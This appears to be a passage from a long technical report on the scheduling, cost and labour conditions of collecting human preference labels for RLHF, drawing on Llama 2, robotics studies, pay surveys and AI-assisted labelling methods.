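Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI soon put the plan into practice in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). They alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labellers and retraining on all the labels collected so far. They also managed the labellers much more closely, training them to match the researchers' judgements, answering their questions in a shared chat room, giving them regular feedback, and measuring agreement throughout the project.

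In the 2020 project, the labellers ended up agreeing with the researchers on 77% of pairs, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The 2019 figures came from questions with four options, so a fair comparison needs a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa. Kappa between researchers on Reddit summaries was about the same in both projects, at 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. Between labellers and researchers, it rose to 0.54 from either 0.17 or 0.28, depending on which of the two conflicting 2019 figures is right.

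The labellers had therefore probably learned to judge the task as the researchers did, and the task itself was probably no easier to judge. They most likely learned this through training and feedback. Collecting in batches gave the team time for both, but a project that collected all its labels in advance would also have had time for them.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes collecting labels in rounds at Anthropic. Crowd workers chatted with the latest models and chose between their replies, and the team updated the reward model and the policy roughly once a week. To test whether the newer labels helped, the team compared two policies that learned from equal amounts of preference data. One used only the original labels, and the other used a mixture that included labels on later models. Crowd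 workers preferred the policy that learned from the mixture.

### Fourteen weeks of Llama 2

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually detailed public record of collection in rounds. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches to train a chatbot. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure.

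| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per conversation | Word fragments per response | Word fragments per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 159 | 547 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 3.9 | 210 | 662 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 259 | 1,008 |

The first seven batches supplied only a fifth of the labels. Touvron and colleagues explain that they recruited more annotators over time and that the annotators became more efficient with practice. Most of the labels therefore apply to responses from later models, which helps the reward model judge the responses on which its accuracy matters most.

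Annotators may have worked faster with practice, but later comparisons gave them more to read and smaller differences to judge. Touvron and colleagues report that the share of near-ties rose dramatically while strong preferences became rarer. They attribute this to the model's improvement, since it is hard to choose between two equally good responses. They also asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. Examples nearly doubled in length, but conversations had about as many turns at the end as at the beginning, so longer responses account for much of the extra reading.

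Close pairs are hard for the reward model too. On helpfulness, it matched 80.7% of human choices that annotators had rated significantly better, but only 54.7% of those they had rated negligibly better or unsure, which is little more than chance. To make better use of the clear cases, the team added a margin to the usual loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)}}$$

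The margin $m$ is largest for a significantly better response and zero for a near-tie, so training pushes the scores further apart when the annotator was sure. In one version, with margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 63.0%. The ratings didn't make up for how unclear the close choices were.

The 14 batches of labels led to five successive major versions of the policy. Touvron and colleagues thought it important to collect new labels on the latest models before each round of tuning, to keep the reward model accurate. They did not test this by training a policy on the same number of older labels. The annotators, the prompts and the amount of data all changed along with the model, so the steady improvement doesn't show how much the new labels contributed.

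### Limiting the shift within a round

Until the fourth version, Meta trained the policy in a way that limits how far it can move in one round. The model wrote $K$ responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and engineers trained the model to imitate it. This method, rejection sampling, can't select any response more than $K$ times as often as the model wrote it:

$$P(\text{selected response is } y) \le K\,\pi(y)$$

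With 10 responses per prompt, the coverage ratio between the selected responses and the model's ordinary ones is therefore at most 10. This limit is only approximate for the new policy, because a model trained to imitate the selected responses won't reproduce them exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it updates the policy at every step and then trains it on its own new responses.

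Training the third version only on selected responses from the second made it worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best responses from all previous rounds and says this solved the problem, but gives no figures. A project that works in rounds should therefore keep material from earlier rounds even after the policy has improved.

Meta also kept public preference data. Before its own labels arrived, the team trained its first reward models on about 1.5 million existing comparisons of other models' responses or human writing, from sources such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Touvron and colleagues saw no harm from keeping this data alongside the new labels, and thought it might stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

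### Schedules in 2026

Weekly batches are still common, according to Lambert's book, updated in September 2026. He says a typical contract with a data vendor lasts six weeks, with a delivery each week. The first weeks are mainly for settling the instructions and the method, and the buyer can expect to throw out a larger share of those early labels. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

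This schedule is less relaxed than the 2019 plan suggests, because engineers have to work around the annotators' bookings even though annotators no longer have to keep pace with a training run. Vendors allocate their workforce weeks or months ahead, so a buyer whose model isn't ready can't always postpone a batch. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that reach the last weeks without clear improvement and have to keep collecting labels on models they don't trust. Data that doesn't fit the buyer's training software often goes out of date before anyone uses it.

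Companies also collect preferences from people who use their products. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two responses and asked which they prefer, and other chatbots have buttons for approving or rejecting a single response. These judgements can arrive continuously and are about a model already in use. But the users are untrained in the task, and the two responses may be nearly the same, as in an example Lambert shows from his own use of ChatGPT. He says companies may use such answers to train the next model or only to compare existing ones. He reports that image generators such as Midjourney do train on which picture a user selects.

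Developers disclose very little about how they collect human preferences, which Lambert calls one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is also unknown. Leading companies treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which gives them a reason not to disclose it. Lambert cites early versions of Claude and Llama 2 as evidence that several rounds of training help, so the public record of collection schedules is at least three years old.

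### Robots that don't wait for an answer

Two robotics projects let people answer whenever they could, by giving the labels a smaller part in training. In the method of Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, an annotator sees two situations that the robot has reached and picks the one closer to the goal. A model fitted to these answers with the Bradley–Terry formula estimates the distance $d$ from each situation to the goal. The robot then picks an earlier situation to return to, with probability proportional to

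$$e^{-\alpha d}$$

and explores at random from there. With $\alpha = 1$, it picks a situation that seems 2 units closer about 7.4 times as often. It still sometimes visits the ones that seem further away, so a wrong label slows the search without closing off any route.

The policy learns from the robot's own attempts, not from the human labels. Training treats each place the robot reached as if it had been the target, and teaches the policy to repeat the actions that led there. The robot can therefore keep practising when nobody provides labels. In simulations, adding a lot of noise to the labels delayed success but didn't prevent it.

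For a simulated kitchen task, 109 people in 13 countries gave 2,678 labels at whatever time suited them. The researchers suggested that each person give 30 labels, which took less than two minutes on average. At that pace, all the labels took under three hours of work in total. The robot learned better from these labels than from 1,670 labels given by four people, but the larger crowd also gave 60% more labels, so the result doesn't show that having a greater variety of people helped.

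Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, extended the method so that robots can train without anyone returning them to a starting position. The robot ignores situations it probably can't reach from where it is. The table shows how infrequent human answers were when both teams trained physical robots.

| Task | Labels | Hours of training | Labels per hour |
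|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing an object (Torne) | About 130 | 20 | 6.5 |
| Drawing (Torne) | 150 | 6 | 25 |
| Driving across a living room (Balsells) | 453, from 40 people | 8 | 57 |
| Pushing a bowl (Balsells) | 200, from 22 people | 1 | 200 |

At 4 seconds a label, people spent about half an hour of an eight-hour day labeling for the living-room robot. These counts don't include the five to ten demonstrations that people had to steer the robots through beforehand.

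The method works only when success means reaching a recognisable state, such as a bowl in the right place. It wouldn't transfer directly to a chatbot, because a chatbot can't practise reaching a good answer without some way to judge which answers are good.

### Stored labels first, fresh ones later

A project can also start with labels it already has and collect new ones only where those leave doubt. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, develops two algorithms of this kind. Both estimate how probable different reward functions are, using the stored preferences and an estimate of each rater's competence. Then, in a method called posterior sampling, they draw one reward function at random according to those probabilities, act as if it were correct, and update the probabilities with what they learn. One of them, PSPL, also learns from comparisons of whole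 trajectories during training.

How many more labels a team needs depends on how accurate its raters are. Suppose three stored labels all favour behaviour A over behaviour B, and the two were equally likely to be better before any labels were collected. If the raters are right 75% of the time and err independently, the odds that A is better are $3^3$, or 27 to 1, and the team can spend its budget elsewhere. If they are right only 55% of the time, the odds are about 1.8 to 1, and it is still unclear which behaviour is better. A team that assumed 75% accuracy when the true figure was 55% would stop collecting labels too soon.

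Agnihotri proves limits on how far PSPL's final policy can fall short of the best one, and compares PSPL with methods that use only stored preferences, including DPO. He concludes that collecting new preferences during training is necessary for the best results when the best policy is very different from the one that generated the stored data. When the two policies are similar, a project may need few new labels or none.

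### How long should a round last?

The best interval between rounds depends on how quickly the policy moves away from the labelled behaviour and how much time each round adds. Suppose a project buys 60,000 labels from a crowd that produces 10,000 a day, and each round needs two more days for checking and retraining. Suppose also that training makes a typical response 22,000 times as probable in total, in equal steps.

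| Rounds | Total days | Days annotators wait between batches | Change in probability per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 22,000 times |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 148 times |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 7.4 times |
| 10 | 26 | 18 | 2.7 times |
| 20 | 46 | 38 | 1.6 times |

The first few rounds remove most of the shift, while later rounds mainly add waiting time. This fits Kim and colleagues' theoretical result that two well-designed rounds can be enough. Between rounds, a vendor can give annotators other customers' work, or annotators can keep labelling the previous policy's responses while the next policy trains. Slightly old responses may do little harm, since Tang and colleagues found that lightly shuffling a policy's training data made no difference.

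How often to collect labels also depends on whether labels or practice are harder to obtain. Torne and colleagues varied the interval between label requests from 1 to 500 practice episodes in a simulated four-room maze, with computer-generated labels. When they asked more often, the robot needed less practice but more labels. They therefore suggest long intervals in simulation, where practice is quick, and short ones on physical robots, where it is slow. This test used one simple task, and the labels only guided exploration, so the trade-off may differ for a chatbot whose policy learns from the reward model's scores.

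A project can tell when it needs another round by having people label a small sample of the current policy's responses and checking how often the frozen reward model agrees with them. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. But agreement can also fall because the responses in each pair are closer in quality. If pairs were spread equally across Llama 2's four ratings of preference strength, its helpfulness model's accuracy would average 66%. If the shares were instead 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from the strongest preferences to near-ties, the average would be 62%, even though the model was no worse at any level. The project should therefore compare agreement on pairs with the same strength of preference before it pays for a new batch.

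## What do the labels cost the buyer and the worker?

Before a project pays for a batch of labels, it has to estimate the bill, and the time people spend judging is only part of it. Annotators also have to learn the task, the project throws some answers away, and the platform charges a fee. If $N$ pairs each get $k$ answers that take $t$ seconds, the cost is roughly

$$\text{cost} = (1+f)\,w\left[\frac{Nk(t+u)}{3600\,(1-d)} + Ah\right] + F$$

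Here $w$ is the hourly wage, $u$ is the paid waiting time per answer in seconds, and $d$ is the share of answers that the project discards. Each of $A$ annotators spends $h$ paid hours on tests and training, and the platform's fee is a fraction $f$ of the wages. $F$ is the cost of the project's own staff, who write the instructions and check the answers.

Suppose a project wants three answers on each of 10,000 pairs, an answer takes a minute with no waiting, and the wage is $15 an hour. The costs build up like this:

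| What the project pays for | Running total |
|---|---|
| One answer per pair | $2,500 |
| Three answers per pair | $7,500 |
| Replacing the tenth of answers it discards | $8,333 |
| Half an hour of training for each of 200 workers | $9,833 |
| A platform fee of one third | $13,111 |

Each pair costs $1.31, not including the project's staff. This is about five times the 25 cents in wages paid for a single answer.

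*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* reports a total cost of $416 for 5,000 labelled TikTok comments, or 8.3 cents each. Workers on the platform Prolific earned £9 an hour for a 20-minute test, a one-hour pilot and three hours of main work. The amounts correspond to six workers, who received £234 between them, 31% of it for the test and pilot. Prolific's fee added £77.92, a third of the workers' pay.

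### What buyers pay

Published prices for one human label range from those 8 cents to more than $10. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that its preference pairs cost $0.10 to $0.70 each. Fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled them, taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, and some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay. *Balancing the Budget* (2025), which compares ways of spending money on training data, uses a 2021 estimate for the price of a human-annotated example. Lambert gives the highest figures, for preference data in 2026.

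| Source | What the buyer gets | Price each |
|---|---|---|
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | A hate-speech label from Prolific workers | $0.083 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | A preference from trained annotators | $0.10 to $0.70 |
| *Balancing the Budget* | An annotated example of any kind | $0.50 to $1.00 |
| Lambert | A preference for training a language model | $1 to over $10 |

Differences in time and wages can account for most of this range. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS on what doctors and lawyers earn by training AI, reports that simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour and work for licensed professionals pays $75 to $200. It cites figures compiled from salary websites by Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. At $12 an hour, a 20-second judgement costs 7 cents in wages. At $111 an hour, Mercor's stated average,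 a 12-minute judgement like those in the *Cheems* project would cost $22.

Advertised rates are higher still. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* cites a Bloomberg report of offers up to $400 an hour for lawyers and $170 for physicists. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 rates collected by a job board. These are offers rather than earnings, and they cover many kinds of work besides comparing responses.

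Asghari and colleagues simulated gathering 200,000 labels in advance. At Lambert's prices, that many labels from people would cost $200,000 to $2 million. The fewer than 20,000 online labels that matched them would cost at most a tenth as much if the price per label were the same, but a vendor might charge more to keep people available during training.

Buyers also pay for data they never use. Lambert puts a smaller six-week contract at about $500,000, and thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model. He also describes vendors that did not deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

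### When does waiting cost more than extra labels?

If collection in advance needs $R$ times as many labels as online collection, people spend $RNt$ seconds on it. Online, they spend $N(t+u)$ seconds, including the wait. Online collection therefore takes less of people's time only while

$$u < t(R-1)$$

With 5-second labels and a tenfold saving, the limit is 45 seconds of waiting per label. It changes a great deal with both numbers:

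| Time per label | $R = 1$ | $R = 1.5$ | $R = 7$ | $R = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0 | 2.5 seconds | 30 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 0 | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 minute | 0 | 30 seconds | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 0 | 2.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |

The right-hand column uses the saving that Asghari and colleagues measured. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos found roughly a sevenfold saving in their tournament simulation, and Melikidze and colleagues found a 1.5-fold saving for reward models. Both savings came from choosing better pairs, not from labelling newer behaviour, and none of the three studies used human labels. Ziegler and colleagues did use human labels, and the ratio on their two style tasks was close to 1, so the saving would not offset any waiting.

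When each judgement is short, the time an annotator spends waiting can quickly cancel out the time saved by online collection. The Atari run of 2017 took about a day and used 5,500 labels. If one person had stayed on call throughout, each label would have taken about 16 seconds of that person's time, 5 of them spent judging. Online collection would then have saved time only if collection in advance needed more than 3.2 times as many labels. Waiting matters less with long chatbot responses, because each pair takes minutes to read and the delay adds only a few seconds.

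Repeated labelling moves the limit if the two arrangements use different numbers of answers per pair. With $k_{\text{adv}}$ answers in advance and $k_{\text{on}}$ online, it becomes

$$u < \frac{k_{\text{adv}}}{k_{\text{on}}}\,Rt - t$$

This assumes that the repetition doesn't change $R$, the ratio of pairs needed. If both arrangements use three answers per pair, the limit stays at 45 seconds per answer. If a project asks three people online because it can't screen them in time, but only one person in advance, the limit drops to about 12 seconds. With three answers in advance and one online, it rises to 145 seconds. *Crowd-PrefRL* simulates crowds that give 15 answers per pair. With that many online and one in advance, online collection would take more time even if nobody waited.

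Whether online collection is cheaper for the buyer also depends on whether the buyer pays workers for the time they spend waiting. A buyer who pays per label does not. If a worker earns $15 per hour of judging but waits 45 seconds after every 5-second answer, they make $1.50 for each hour on call. The buyer pays a tenth of what collection in advance would cost, but collection takes up the same amount of human time.

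The hardware can sit idle instead of the workers, as it did when Ziegler and colleagues kept a reserve of unanswered questions. *Balancing the Budget* gives a rental price of about $1.75 an hour for the graphics processor used in its experiments, while a Prolific worker paid £9 an hour costs about $12 before the fee. For a small model, it is therefore cheaper to leave the hardware idle than a worker. A large model might train on 64 such processors at $112 an hour, which would give the buyer a strong reason to keep workers waiting.

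### The same work in smaller shares

Judging 5,500 pairs at 5 seconds each takes about 7.6 hours. Dividing the work among 100 people gives each person 55 labels, or less than five minutes of work, but doesn't reduce the total. Any preparation each person needs adds to it.

A worker who does only a small share of one project may still have a heavy working day. At $15 an hour, a worker earns $1.15 for those 55 labels and would need about 105 such jobs, each with its own instructions, to fill eight hours. Finding the jobs would also be work, but no project's label count would reflect that time.

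Small earnings can also be hard to collect. Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, summarises an investigation by the news site Rest of World that followed a Venezuelan family doing data work. The family earned $20 on their best day in December 2020. After the task that paid this disappeared, they earned too little to reach the $5 weekly minimum that the platform Hive required before it paid out.

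### Pay and working conditions

Workers can earn far less than the advertised hourly rate. Dagens PS cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle about a company that promised Swedish-speaking data labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

Pay also depends on where people live and who hires them. Scale AI's platform Outlier advertises up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines and up to $180 for physicians in the United States. This gap reflects qualifications as well as location, since the tasks range from rating responses to writing complex heart cases, although Cook calls them the same work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, compares pay for more similar work. For a typical kind of work open to US residents in late 2026, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one.

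Workers may not be paid in full even after they finish. Outlier's terms allow it to withhold some or all of a worker's earnings if it finds a violation, and to close an account without notice. Dagens PS mentions a worker who lost $3,000 when a platform closed an account over alleged cheating, which the worker denies. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelance communications expert describes a project on which the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers who ran over received no pay for it. The workforce also tripled, so people had to compete for tasks. This report comes from one person, whose name was changed, but it describes a risk that hourly rates don't reflect.

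*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists waiting for work, unpaid training time, time pressure and unclear evaluation among the workers' problems. It also finds that they value the work's flexibility and accessibility. The report raises concerns about the lack of mental health protections too. Preference labelling can expose people to distressing text, because annotators have to read harmful responses to mark them as worse. In the run where Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the reward, anyone labelling at the time would have seen a stream of sexually explicit text.

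A court in San Francisco has given preliminary approval to a proposed settlement in a case over Scale AI's platform workers, though the company denies wrongdoing. Plaintiffs in a separate class action accuse Mercor of wrongly classifying more than 30,000 professionals. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, and he expects training AI to become a large part of most jobs. At a meeting in 2024, AI companies and outsourcing firms agreed that pay should improve, but Cook notes that no workers were present when the discussion turned to representation.

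### What changes when the work comes first?

Collecting labels in advance mainly removes the annotators' wait for the next pair. If all the pairs are ready at the start, annotators can choose their hours and stop whenever they like. The buyer also has less reason to set a strict time limit for each answer, because a slow answer doesn't hold up a training run, but can still set one to save money.

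Collecting labels before training leaves the hourly rate and the platform's terms unchanged. Unpaid training for workers may become a bigger problem, because a larger crowd means more people who each have to qualify for a shorter job. Work can also be less regular, since an online project offers some throughout the model's training, while a project that buys all its labels at once offers a lot and then nothing. If that project recruits three times as many people to finish sooner, each gets a third of the work on average.

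Collecting labels in advance could make distressing material easier or harder to deal with. A project with stored responses can screen them and warn annotators before anyone starts, while an online policy may begin to produce material nobody expected. But if one response pair in a hundred is disturbing and the project screens none of them, annotators would see 2,000 disturbing pairs while producing 200,000 labels in advance, compared with 200 while producing 20,000 online. Splitting the work among more people would reduce each person's exposure but not the total.

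### Labels from AI models

An AI model can label pairs for a small fraction of the price of human labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. The human labels cost 77 times as much per comment. Lambert puts the cost of an AI preference at less than a cent, which makes a human one at least 100 times as expensive.

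*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reports that AI labels train a model about as well as human ones for summarising and dialogue, but warns that the AI judge's biases can distort what the new model learns. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI labels are much less noisy than human ones but much more biased. If a buyer spent the savings on asking the same model about each pair many times, the answers would mostly repeat its biases.

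*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares several ways of labelling with a set of labels that its human annotators had already checked:

| Who labelled the pairs | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

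The gap between people and AI models is twice as wide on subjective pairs, where people's opinions matter most to a project. The high scores for the combined methods need some caution because the annotators who made the reference labels could use search engines and chatbots, which may favour methods that also use AI. The examples in the last row came from the same checked set.

The researchers found AI models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on maths and programming, where few people are experts in every problem. But fully automatic labelling did not give satisfactory results.

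They also work through a budget of $50,000, which would buy 100,000 human labels at 50 cents each. Alternatively, they suggest spending half on 50,000 human labels and the other half on AI work, made up of 500,000 guided AI labels at 5 cents each and several million automatic checks at a cent each. But the guided labels alone would use up the $25,000 set aside for AI work. Buying 250,000 of them instead would leave enough for 1.25 million automatic checks, which still gives more than the million pairs they promise.

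### Sending only some pairs to people

It is cheaper to let an AI model label most pairs and ask people about those it is likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts by having a language model label every pair, then fits a reward model to those labels and ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels. The method keeps labels with strong agreement and, without asking anyone, reverses those where the reward model strongly favours the other response. People judge pairs from the doubtful range in between, and each human answer counts four times in training the next reward model. The process then repeats.

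With human labels on 6% of Anthropic's dialogue pairs, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. For Reddit summaries, human labels on 7% of the data raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting labels and used another AI model to compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
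|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people judging random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people judging selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

However, nobody gave new labels for this experiment. Xu and colleagues took the "human" answers from the original datasets after reversing a quarter of the dialogue labels and a fifth of the summary labels. They reversed the labels that disagreed with a reward model fitted to the original human labels, because they judged many of these to be mistakes. The corrected labels did train better models, but a reward model can also predict them, which makes the task easier than it would be with real annotators. People make mistakes on doubtful pairs, and counting each answer four times would amplify those mistakes.

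Other schemes divide the work by how uncertain the AI model is. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the easiest items to a fast language model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model and the hardest to people. On common benchmarks, it cut the cost of labelling by 78.51% while keeping the error rate under control. Guaranteeing an error rate in this way requires a correct answer to measure errors against, which a question of taste may not have.

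Uncertainty is also a poor guide to mistakes that people and models share. *JABER* (2026) addresses this by starting from an existing label and choosing which check to make next, allowing for a persistent bias common to the annotators. It describes a related method, QUORUM, that divides a fixed budget between people and language models and can buy several judgements on the same item.

A buyer saves money by sending only a few pairs to people, even if those pairs are hard to judge. Suppose a project has 100,000 pairs, and an ordinary human label costs $1 and an AI label costs one cent. Human labels for every pair would cost $100,000. AI labels for every pair plus human labels for 6% of them would cost $7,000. If that 6% took three times as long to judge and people earned the same hourly rate, the total would be $19,000.

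Annotators would have less work, and nearly all of it would be difficult. They would also have to wait while the reward model found the next doubtful pairs. Xu and colleagues recommend splitting the human labels into about two batches, since smaller batches brought no clear benefit and added more delays.
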